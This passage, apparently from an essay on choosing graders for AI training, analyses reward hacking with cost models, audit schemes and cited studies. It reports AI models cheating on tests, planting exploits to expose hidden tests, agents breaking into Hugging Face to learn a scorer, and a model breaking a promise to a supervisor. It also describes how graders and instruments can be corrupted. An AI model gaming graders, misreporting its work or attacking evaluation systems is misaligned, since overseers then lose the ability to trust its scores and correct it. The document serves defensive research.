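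| Independent instruments can repeat the reading | Combine graders with different pretraining, data and raters | A separate set of labels for each grader | Errors that all readers of the same text share |
| The outcome persists for later measurement | Store outputs and judge them again with better graders | New labels in every round, and retraining | Effects that appear only in use |

Repeated and later judgements are the easiest to provide, but graders' errors are correlated, which limits how much further opinions help. Developers can act on a later judgement by retraining the policy, and restarting from the original model helps remove what the policy learned from the earlier mistake.

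A bridge that hasn't been built can't affect a rating, however many labels are collected. A fine proportional to the size of a false claim can at least make the expected penalty grow with the claim, much as faking a heavier load takes more gravel. But the fine works only when the auditor finds the falsehood. If the auditor reads the same report as the rater, an optimizer that can deceive the auditor avoids the fine however large the false claim is.

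An auditor with an instrument removes that weakness without having to measure everything. Suppose developers have 1,000 bridge designs to score and a load test costs $10,000. Testing every bridge costs $10 million. If an engineer rates all the reports and the developers build and test a random 5%, the tests cost $500,000, and a fine of more than 19 points per false point makes exaggeration lose points on average. The optimizer must not be able to tell in advance which bridges the developers will test, or it will exaggerate only about the others, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions only during tests. The developers also can't save much more by testing one bridge in a thousand with a fine of 1,000 points per false point. Wang and colleagues' severe fines at an audit rate of 2% hardly improved on no audits, and a rarer, larger fine would probably make training even more erratic.

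For mathematics and some software, a sound proof checker can replace the measuring instrument. If the checker never accepts an invalid proof, no amount of search will produce a false pass. But it guarantees only the theorem as written, and a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the developers intended.

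## Choosing graders as optimizers become more capable

A more capable optimizer can use less computing time both to do honest work and to corrupt a grader by finding its errors. The choice of grader depends on which of these times falls faster. Suppose honest work on a task takes 1,000 hours of computing and corrupting the grader takes 4,000. If each new generation of models halves the time for honest work and quarters the time for corruption, both take 250 hours after two generations. After three, honest work takes 125 hours and corruption takes about 63. If the rates were reversed, the same grader would get safer with every generation.

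Developers also move on to harder tasks once a model has little left to learn from the old ones. This makes honest work harder again, but the same grader is no harder to corrupt. A model that did the old tasks honestly may therefore cheat on the new ones.

Greater capability helps less with corrupting the physical link in a measurement. A cleverer seller still needs gravel to make a weighbridge read too high. Capability does help an optimizer find an easier substitute, as when the evolved circuits used radio waves, and it helps a great deal with corrupting the software and records around an instrument. As optimizers improve, the easiest link to corrupt is increasingly likely to be digital.

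### When an agent can spend effort on its grader

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy, clarity and security. The grader covers only some of these qualities. The agent acts as if each quality had the weight

λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (weight for the developers), if the grader covers it,

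(1 − λ) × (weight for the developers), if it does not.

Here λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the agent follows the score instead of the developers' aims. Wang and Huang prove that, if effort has diminishing returns, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the grader misses. Suppose two qualities matter equally, effort e produces quality √e, and the grader scores only one of them, at its proper weight. With λ at 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23%.

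No false reading occurs anywhere in this result, so an incorruptible instrument that covered the same qualities would cause the same loss.

Developers can predict which qualities a reward will exaggerate by calculating what Wang and Huang call the distortion index, the ratio of the agent's weight on a quality to the developers' own. If a reward model gives pleasing the user twice the weight the developers would, and λ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and the agent will put too much effort into pleasing the user. But developers can calculate the index only for qualities they have listed, and many exploits involve something nobody listed.

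Wang and Huang's other proof concerns agents with tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a tenth of all pairs interact, 10 tools give about 15 qualities and 100 tools give 595. A grader that covers one quality per tool then covers 69% of the qualities with 10 tools and 17% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

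Their earlier result doesn't establish their further claim that the distortion must therefore grow. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5, the loss works out to 5% when the grader covers half the qualities and only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred, because the agent then treats nearly all the qualities alike. The loss does grow, from 11% to 80%, if the covered qualities share a fixed total reward, so that each counts for more as coverage shrinks. Fixing the total may well be closer to real training, but it is an extra assumption.

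So far, the agent has treated its grader as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to assess, and that a more capable agent may then produce worse results. They have only a partial proof. Their formula gives the agent no reason to degrade the grader, because the agent only loses reward when the grader stops covering a quality. The conjecture therefore requires a grader that gives credit for what it can no longer check, like a hurried reader who approves a program too tangled to follow.

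A small example shows how the conjecture could come true. Suppose an agent has B units of effort and spends w on the work and m on degrading the grader. Its score is √w + tm, where √w is the quality of the work and t is how much each unit of effort spent on degradation adds. The agent stops adding work when another unit would raise the score by less than t, which happens at w = 1/(4t²). If t is 0.05, the agent stops at 100 units of work, and quality is √100, or 10. If B is more than 100, the agent spends the rest on degradation, so quality stays at 10 however capable the agent becomes.

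Quality falls only if degradation becomes more effective as the agent improves. For example, if t is B/2,000, quality above the threshold is 1,000/B, so it drops from 10 at a budget of 100 to 2.5 at a budget of 400. Whether greater capability helps or harms the developers depends on how quickly t rises, and nobody has measured that for a real grader.

### How often current models cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking don't consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites three conflicting comparisons. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that more capable models cheat more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench test, more capable models also cheated more often, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On another test, SpecBench,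 more capable models cheated less.

The cheating rates that the AI safety company Gray Swan released in December 2026 also vary too much between developers for capability alone to explain them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A low rate could mean that training discouraged the model from cheating, that it can do the tasks honestly, or that it recognizes this kind of test, none of which would make the graders harder to corrupt.

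Task difficulty also seems to matter. Rogero describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. We would expect this if models tend to cheat when corrupting the grader takes less effort than doing the task honestly.

Some of the highest cheating rates come from METR, whose earlier tests of o3 found far more cheating on some tasks than on others. Rogero recounts that METR's report on February and March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR decided that the results were not a robust measure of the model's abilities.

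Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Agents may also attack outside systems to learn how a scorer works. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer, rather than to steal the answers. One incident doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that secrecy protects a grader only while the scoring method is harder to uncover than the task is to do. After incidents with its own models, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in reinforcement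 learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Agents that aim at the grader's output

An agent can exploit a grader without knowing that the grader exists, as the simulated robot hand did. An agent that knows what a grader is can also look for the grader's errors by reasoning, including errors it was never rewarded for exploiting in training. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is a high evaluation, however good the evaluator. Such an agent searches the plans it can devise for the one the grader rates highest, and if the agent is capable, that plan is likely to exploit a mistake by the grader. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could devise, so it would have to improve whenever the agent did.

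Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about his mother's assessment of how hard he works. The second child has a reason to deceive his mother, which the first lacks, and he gets better at deceiving her as he grows cleverer.

One objection is that every agent that plans must compare its plans somehow, and its own judgement will contain errors too. Turner answers that using a judgement is different from aiming at its output. Someone who cares about a friend uses judgement to decide how to help, but doesn't look for situations that would create a false impression that the friend is well. This seems right, but it doesn't tell developers how to produce such an agent. Training reinforces whatever scored well, and if the grader can rarely be fooled, an agent that cares about the task and an agent that aims at the grade will both score well.

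Another reply is that Turner asks too much of graders. A grader can be wrong about some plans as long as finding its mistakes takes more effort than doing the work. AI critics and better tools may keep that effort high as agents improve. But developers would need to know roughly how much effort it takes to find the easiest mistake, and an agent that actively looks for mistakes is likely to reduce it.

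Experiments can help determine whether training produces agents that aim at a grader's output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour and developers who want the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far the model follows what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or take it for a test.

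They applied this method to versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In a separate test on coding style, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised its gap from 33 points to 86.

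The increase varied between tests, and o3 is now an old model. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked. The results still count against the view that reward shapes a model without the model ever representing that reward. Højmark and colleagues, citing Turner, accept that reward can work this way, but late in this run the model's beliefs about its grader had a large effect on its behavior.

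Models trained with flawed graders can also learn a habit of cheating that carries over to other tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported training a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, this model cheated and hacked on many graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The damage seems limited to graded tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but a deployed agent may often mistake ordinary work for a graded task.

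The same blog summarizes a comment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from looser rubrics, where it can only improve its grade through flattery or slanted presentation. On this view, models treat people more like rubrics, so they misbehave towards users in subtler ways. The choice of grader for coding tasks may then affect how a model treats other automatic systems more than how it treats people.

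### Two graders for the same programs

Comparisons between graders usually involve different tasks, so differences between the graders are hard to separate from differences between the tasks. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) avoided this problem by using two graders to select from the same kind of samples. In each task, the optimizer drew random programs of a few arithmetic steps and tried to match a hidden program of four steps. One grader ran each program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The other was a simple model, trained on 1,000 labelled programs, that predicted this count from the program's length and the steps it contained.

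| Programs drawn | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned grader's choice, as a share of the best by execution | 100% | 64% | 40% | 31% | 13% |

Selecting outputs by executing them raised the share that were correct from 8% with one draw to 83% with 2,048. The learned grader's choices were best at about 512 draws and fell to 10% correct at 2,048, even though the scores it gave them kept rising.

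The collapse didn't reappear in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. The simple learned grader levelled off at about 19% correct, which was only 32% of what execution achieved. A stronger learned grader was still improving at 4,096 draws, where its choices averaged 36% correct, or 59% of what execution achieved. A better learned grader therefore gave real protection in this test, but much of the extra search was still wasted.

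Reddy M and Karmakar defined true quality as the result of running the program on those eight inputs, so no grader could outperform execution. The experiment shows how much worse selection can do when it uses a learned imitation of a test instead of the test itself, but it doesn't show that eight inputs are a good test of a program.

They also derive how much extra search an inexact grader needs when scores and quality are jointly Gaussian. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the grader's choice from n samples has ρ times the expected quality of a perfect grader's choice. A grader with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 3,000 samples to match a perfect grader's choice from 16. Expected quality never falls as n grows in this model, so the formula can't predict a collapse. In the larger experiment, most of the learned grader's choices were worse than the formula predicted from its correlation.

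The evidence from real language models is more favourable to learned graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short programming problems, and two AI judges scored them without running them. On 60 problems, the weaker judge's choices had 84% of the best available quality when it chose between two samples, and 73% when it chose among 32. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. But most of the problems were easy for Haiku, and choosing among 32 samples is very little search compared with a training run.

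Reddy M and Karmakar then trained a small Qwen model on such problems for 400 steps with four kinds of reward. One was a deliberately weak reward model that stayed fixed. Two were the same model refitted every 25 steps, using either an AI judge's labels or real test results for a tenth of the recent answers. The last was the test results themselves.

| Reward | Final score from the reward | Final score from real tests | Best score from real tests during training |
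|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Refitted to an AI judge | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Refitted to real tests | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Real tests | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Testing one answer in ten gave 86% of the final score achieved by testing every answer. The AI judge's labels helped less, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. These are single runs, so the gap between the two refitted reward models may be partly luck. Even the policy trained on real tests finished well below its best score, which suggests that unstable training or changes in problem difficulty caused some of the decline in every row. These factors are unlikely to explain the near-total collapse under the fixed reward model, where the answers shrank to about 17 tokens.

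### Random errors and repeatable errors

Training can succeed with a grader that is often wrong. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv and others, 2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 5% to 72% accuracy in mathematics training when 40% of the verdicts were reversed at random, compared with 75% when every verdict was right. At that error rate, a correct answer earns 0.6 points on average and a wrong one 0.4. The difference shrinks from 1 point to 0.2, which makes learning noisier, but no wrong answer earns more on average than a correct one.

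This is good evidence that developers need not reject a grader merely because it makes many errors, but it doesn't show that training tolerates errors an optimizer can seek out. Two checkers that each pass 10% of the starting model's wrong answers would get the same result on an ordinary accuracy test, even if one passes them at random and the other always passes one particular kind. With the first checker, every wrong answer earns 0.1 points on average, which is less than a correct answer earns. With the second, wrong answers of that one kind earn as much as correct answers, so on a hard task the model learns to write them, as it did in Moya and colleagues' experiment.

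A grader's random errors can do harm if a system keeps drawing answers until one passes. If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers at random and correct answers are very rare, the system will get a false pass after about ten draws. Checking the answer again helps, because a wrong answer passes twice only 1% of the time, but it doesn't help if the grader has a blind spot and passes the same wrong answer every time. Developers can therefore learn more from resubmitting a grader's known false passes, unchanged and slightly reworded, than from its error rate.

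AI judges make repeatable errors even on ordinary work. For each problem, Reddy M and Karmakar searched 32 normal solutions for the one that the weaker judge overrated most, and the error averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Solutions from a model told to deceive the judge were no more dangerous, but only because most of them were correct. The search identified overrated solutions using the real test results, which an optimizer that sees only the judge's score would not have. The average therefore shows that a small sample of normal solutions can include a badly overrated one, but not how often selecting by the judge's score would pick it.

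### When a physical test is slow, narrow or dangerous

Physical tests are much harder to corrupt, but a training run can need more scores than they can practically supply. One of Wang and colleagues' audit runs included 307,200 answers. Testing each one in a laboratory at $200 per test would have cost about $61 million, and a laboratory that completed 1,000 tests a week would have needed almost six years.

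Each instrument also measures only some of the qualities that matter. A test of an enzyme's activity doesn't show whether the enzyme is stable or affordable to make, and Wang and Huang's first result predicts that a strong optimizer will neglect whatever the test leaves out. More tests can cover more qualities, but each one adds cost and delay, and someone has to think of it.

The most serious objection to physical measurement is that an instrument misses harms it wasn't built to detect. A meter that records how many bacteria a compound kills gives the same high reading for a medicine and for a poison that would also kill the patient. A person who reads the proposal may notice the danger and stop the experiment. Sometimes the test itself does the harm, as when developers learn whether medical advice is good by waiting to see who gets ill. For such tasks, a grader that works from a description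 is safer because it can reject a proposal before anyone acts on it, even though it is easier to mislead.

Physical measurement can also be corrupted. Reddy M and Karmakar call reality the one reward function that nobody can game, but they also list ways an agent might game it. The agent could attack the measuring apparatus, delay unwelcome results, make only claims that are easy to confirm, or make the world more predictable in harmful ways.

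In biology, for example, Istrate and others (2025) tried to avoid the delay of new experiments. In *rbio1*, they trained a language model to answer questions about cells, using the predictions of other learned models of biology as the reward. These models, called world models, learn from earlier experiments to predict what a cell will do. Istrate and others reported strong results on PerturbQA, a benchmark about how changes to one gene affect others.

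A world model of this kind is still a represented grader, because its scores depend on its own representation of the cell. If it is right about 80% of questions and the language model learns to agree with it perfectly, the language model will score 100% but be right only 80% of the time. That gap gets no larger when the answers are only yes or no, because the optimizer can't choose the questions. It can be much larger when an optimizer designs a new molecule or gene sequence, because the optimizer can search a vast number of designs for ones that the world model overrates, and those designs can score highly without being tested in a cell.

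World models are therefore most useful for choosing which experiments to run, with designs judged by their real results. Those results can also be used to correct the world model, as refitting did for the reward models on a small scale. It is less clear which designs to test. In Reddy M and Karmakar's small artificial tasks, the learned grader improved more from 150 labels on programs it had picked than from 1,500 labels on random programs, but this advantage disappeared on real code.

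### A procedure for choosing a grader

The choice of grader comes down to a few estimates, which developers can make before a training run and repeat for each new model.

1. State the purpose of the task, the range of scores that training will reward, and everything the optimizer can read or change.
2. Estimate the honest cost at the top of that range. For a pass/fail task, this follows from how often the starting model produces a good answer.
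3. Attack each candidate grader with the most capable model available and at least as much computing as training will use. Include its software and records, and take the cheapest successful attack as the corruption cost.
4. Find out what a trustworthy audit costs, how long it takes and how often it detects a false score.
5. Choose the least expensive grader, with audits if necessary, whose corruption cost stays above the honest cost throughout the range. If none qualifies, narrow the range, limit the optimization or leave the task out of training.

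Attacking the grader needs to be much harder than doing the work honestly, because the next model may find an error in the grader that the current one missed. Both difficulties must be measured in the same units, such as hours of computing or nats from the same training method.

For code, tests are usually the best starting point. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs, so that getting a wrong output past them takes 9.2 nats of optimization. On problems the model solves once in 100 attempts, getting a correct output takes 4.6 nats. On problems it solves once in 100,000 attempts, that rises to 11.5 nats, and only 9% of the outputs that pass are correct. Adding a second set of tests, with independent errors at the same rate, would raise that share to 99.9%.

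These figures apply only while the agent can't read or edit the tests or the timer. If it can, one edit may make every test pass, so developers should pay to separate the agent from its grader before buying more tests. Tests also miss poor readability and many security flaws, but reviewers can audit a sample of the programs for these.

For a laboratory result, a learned model and an instrument work well together. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 enzymes, and testing one enzyme's activity costs $200. Testing them all would cost $2 million. Developers could instead have a learned model rank the designs, then test the top 200 and 500 chosen at random, for $140,000. The random tests show how often the learned model is wrong on ordinary designs, and the tests of the top 200 show whether the optimizer has found designs that the model overrates. An enzyme should count as a success only if a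 test confirms its activity.

The instrument needs as much scrutiny as the learned model. If it measures activity by a change in colour, a coloured impurity could easily produce a false reading, so the laboratory should confirm the best results with a test that works on a different principle. Someone also has to screen the designs for danger before the laboratory makes any of them, because neither the ranking nor the activity test would show which ones are dangerous.

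Advice to a user is the hardest of these cases. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the outcome may take years to appear and will depend on much besides the advice. A good answer requires careful thought about that person's circumstances, whereas a flattering one takes almost none. Suppose flattery adds 2 points to a user's rating, an expert audit detects it half the time, and the largest possible deduction is 10 points. Developers would have to audit more than 40% of the answers for flattery to lower the expected score. At $50 per audit, this would cost over $2 million for 100,000 answers.

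Developers can shrink the task by separating out the parts that have better graders. A program can check a tax calculation, and a reviewer can look up a notice period. For the rest of the advice, ratings collected months later are slower but probably reflect its purpose better than ratings on the day, since much of the effect of persuasion fades. If audits and later ratings are still too expensive or too weak, developers should optimize the rest very little, and should not reward the model for how pleased the user was when the conversation ended.
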